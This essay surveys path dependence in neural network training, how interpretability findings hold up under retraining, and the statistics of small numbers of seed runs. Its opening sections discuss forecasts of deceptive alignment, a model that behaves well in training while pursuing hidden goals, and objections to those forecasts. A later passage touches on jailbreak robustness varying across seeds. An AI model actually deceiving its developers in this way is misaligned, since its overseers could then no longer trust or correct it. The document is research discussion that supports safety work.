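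In the comments, Hubinger put the chance of eventual deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, though he warned readers not to take his numbers too seriously. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* assumes pretraining followed by human feedback on diverse tasks, and puts the chance below 1%. The recipes differ, but such a wide gap suggests that reasoning from a recipe doesn't yet narrow the answer much.

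### Objections to the forecast

One commenter disputed Hubinger's claim that a deceptive model is simpler than an honest one. To behave well in training, a deceptive model also needs a full description of what its developers want, as part of its knowledge of the world. An honest model could use that same description as its goal, so its goal need not take more weights to specify. This removes much of the deceptive model's supposed advantage, though it doesn't show that training would produce the honest one.

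Another objection was that apparent biases of gradient descent can come from details of the data. Hubinger's example was that networks learn to sort objects by colour rather than shape. The commenter discussed a similar bias towards texture over shape, and attributed it to a common form of augmentation that often crops images too tightly to show the overall shape. With looser crops, the commenter said, networks learn shapes. Hubinger replied that predicting what a network will learn requires knowing both the data and the training method's biases. That seems right, but it also makes his kind of forecast harder, because a minor setting such as the crop size could reverse it.

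A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post raised a further objection, that a small deliberate change could redirect training even if reruns from nearly all random starts led to the same kind of model. In the commenter's example, a small network was trained on toy data for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and then without it. This led to a different boundary between the classes than training with no penalty at all, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

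The commenter also considered an outcome that only one random start in 10¹⁵ would lead to. Someone who had rerun the recipe a million times would probably never have seen it. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, picking out that outcome takes about 50 bits of information, or 50 yes-or-no choices. A simple change to training might easily supply that much.

Another commenter accepted all this but would not call it path dependence, because the path doesn't affect the outcome among the runs that the recipe normally produces. That sense of the term is the relevant one for predicting an ordinary rerun. But developers who want to steer a model early in training, or who worry that an attacker might, can't conclude from consistent reruns that early changes will have no effect.

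### Where the evidence on path dependence stands

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and treated high and low path dependence as ends of a continuum. He based this partly on grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic suddenly starts answering unseen questions correctly, long after it has fitted its training examples. He took this to mean that training always arrives at the same algorithm. Later work on modular addition makes that doubtful, because networks that give the same correct answers can still use different frequencies. An audience member also noted that grokking had disappeared when weight decay was turned off, so it depends on the training recipe.

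He cited the BERT models that had similar ordinary test scores but generalised very differently as evidence of high path dependence. The study of 278 small transformers also supports this, since models with nearly the same loss differed widely in what they could learn next. But the predictions of the larger Pythia models slowly became more similar. One commenter suggested that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours, which fits these results better than the view that it is high or low across the board.

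*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* proposes that path dependence in fine-tuning depends on how thoroughly a model was pretrained. Separate fine-tuning runs of BERT often end in different basins, while those of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, do not. The post predicts that fine-tuning will be path-dependent for large language models pretrained on a single pass through their data, so developers would need to look inside the fine-tuned models. The post was written in about two hours and says that experiments could test its claims. The fine-tuning experiments by Kwok and colleagues don't fit the proposal well, because longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

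Forecasts with narrower aims may do better. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studies tasks where a model has to give a random answer. It describes a search for introductory text that would make a base model from one family spread its answers as a fine-tuned model from another family does. The paper reports that the resulting spread can predict how the other family's fine-tuning concentrates its answers. But the search selected each text for its match with the fine-tuned model, so the result is partly a fit to a known outcome. For open-ended answers such as random colour names, the set of 100 texts could not recover the base model's version of the spread.

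### Two inferences that fail

Knowing that developers trained a model to do X doesn't establish why the model does X. Training rewards outputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on the training data. In the real experiment behind Hubinger's coin game, the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Anyone who had watched it only in training could have said that it was pursuing the coin. Moving the coin distinguishes the two explanations, because the agent still goes right.

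The training history supports only the conclusion that the model's mechanism, whatever it is, scores well on inputs like those in training. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by testing the model on inputs for which the candidate mechanisms give different answers, or by examining the mechanism directly.

People can sometimes understand a trained network even when nobody could have derived it from its recipe. No one could have calculated in advance which representations Chughtai and colleagues' main network would learn, because the recipe left that open. Training had settled it by the time they examined the weights, and they were able to recover the network's algorithm.

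Conversely, being able to derive a result doesn't guarantee understanding it. The formula for very wide networks can predict how an image classifier will label a photograph, but nobody could tell which features of the photograph matter by reading the enormous matrix the formula uses.

A better argument for pessimism about explaining large models is that an explanation may cover the inputs researchers tested but miss a mechanism that only a rare input would activate. This problem comes from the size of the network and the number of possible inputs, so it would remain even if every run of the recipe produced identical weights.

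### Matching the evidence to the claim

Many disputes about explanations come from evidence for one kind of claim being used to support another.

| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | "This head in this model copies names" | Interventions on those weights, over the full range of inputs the claim covers | The recipe, or a circuit in another run |
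| A recipe | "Models trained this way learn to add longer numbers" | Several runs with new starting weights and data orders, including the failures | A detailed study of one checkpoint |
| Networks in general | "Language models form induction heads" | Runs across architectures, sizes and data sets, with a definition of the structure fixed in advance | Many seeds of one recipe |
| What in training caused a trait | "These sentences taught the model this rule" | Retraining with the suspected cause removed, repeated over several seeds | The trait itself, plus the presence of the suspected cause |

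*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) shows what a causal test involves. The researchers trained five language models on about 2.4 million sentences, with different starting weights but the same data order. To test whether a model had learned a point of grammar from certain sentences, they retrained the model without those sentences, kept the rest in the same order, and compared the two versions after the same number of passes through the data.

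Even this comparison needs care, because removing any sentences changes the gradients, and tiny changes can lead a run to different final weights. Removing the same number of random sentences would show how much of the difference appears regardless of which sentences are removed. If removing the suspected sentences has a larger effect, and that effect repeats over several sets of starting weights, it is reasonable to attribute the trait to those sentences.

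*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) ran two training stages in both possible orders and got clearly different models. The gap between them was 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread from retraining one stage with three seeds. The paper rightly did not claim that the order caused the difference, because it had only one run of each order. It also noted that three seeds give "an observed spread, not a floor".

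### What five runs can establish

Suppose researchers train five models and find the same circuit in all of them. If a share f of all runs of the recipe would lack the circuit, the probability that five independent runs all have it is

(1 − f)⁵

For f = 0.45, this is 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. So even if 45% of runs lacked the circuit, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. At the usual 95% level, the five runs rule out only failure rates above about 45%. In general, after n runs without a failure, the upper limit is

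f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the property | Failure rate still compatible at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may well be zero. If researchers already have good reason to expect the property, for example because it is the only efficient way to do the task, they can reasonably be more confident than the table alone would justify. The calculation also covers only the kinds of variation in the sample, so five runs with different starting weights but the same data order give little evidence about other data orders.

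The same arithmetic applies to rare successes. Of the 278 transformers in the city experiment, 62 generalised by the researchers' standard. A team that trained only five would have had about a 28% chance of seeing no successes, and might have concluded that the recipe could not produce one. Disproving a universal claim takes far fewer runs than supporting one, because one clear counterexample is enough.

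### Do explanations survive retraining?

Before testing whether a retrained model has "the same" circuit, researchers have to decide what counts as the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence. Two components may perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar positions in the network, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space.

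Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on attention heads that look at the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, each head's score is the average attention that it pays to the token just before:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here A(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it. If those shares are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 in a four-token sentence, the score is 0.7. Trott computed this score for nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, using 16 checkpoints from each run.

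The heads appeared at around 1,000 steps in every run. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more sharply. The heads' positions varied considerably more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes. A claim about when such a head forms is therefore more likely to hold after retraining than a claim about where it is. However, the study measured where the heads direct their attention, which is not enough to establish what the rest of the network uses them for.

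*Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) examined models that predict whether immune-cell receptors will bind to protein fragments. For two such models, the explanations looked similar across three random seeds, but different explanation methods could disagree about the same trained model.

*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) found much less consistency in vision transformers. It decoded each model's representation of each image patch and used the results to classify the model as aligned, inverted or unexplainable. The training set-up made some outcomes more likely, but three seeds of one configuration produced all three outcomes. The paper shows that an explanation of one model can fail for a rerun, but both studies used only three seeds per configuration, too few to estimate how often this would happen.

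An interpretability tool that works on one model may not work on another that behaves the same way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have an odd behaviour to test whether interpretability methods find it. They built 61 of these from two base models of about a billion weights each, using seven training methods and three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

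Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, they identified a model's quirk 41.1% of the time when the model had been trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time when it had learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs. Changing the source of the training data also made a large difference for one quirk. So a method that succeeds on one model may fail on another that behaves in almost the same way.

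Reshuffling the training data had little effect on these scores. But Szablewski and colleagues checked this for only one quirk, a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, and with only three data orders. Their methods were generally poor at finding that quirk, so the scores had less room to vary. All the reruns also started from the same pretrained model, which makes this an easier test than pretraining again with a new seed.

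### What developers and researchers can do

An evaluation or explanation applies to a particular set of weights, so anyone who publishes one should identify those weights exactly, for instance with a hash. If developers retrain the model, they need to check whether the findings still hold, even if the recipe and average loss are the same, unless the new run reproduces the weights bit for bit. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so an explanation of the base model is only a hypothesis about the fine-tuned one.

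The same caution applies to safety tests. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the average score of one data recipe had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points when estimated from one pretraining seed and one post-training seed. A smaller difference between two recipes could easily come from the seeds.

Researchers don't always have to start again when they check an explanation on a retrained model. If the original explanation describes a component by what it does, they can search the retrained model for a component with that function and repeat the key interventions. If it gives only a layer and head number, they have much less information to guide the search.

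Researchers can use saved checkpoints to test explanations of how a structure developed. Saphra recommends applying any interpretation method to multiple checkpoints, early and late, and several public model families already include them. Runs with extra seeds support claims about the training recipe, especially if some vary only the starting weights and others only the data order. A developer who can afford only one full-sized run can train a few smaller models and check whether a finding repeats across them, but still has to test the large model itself.
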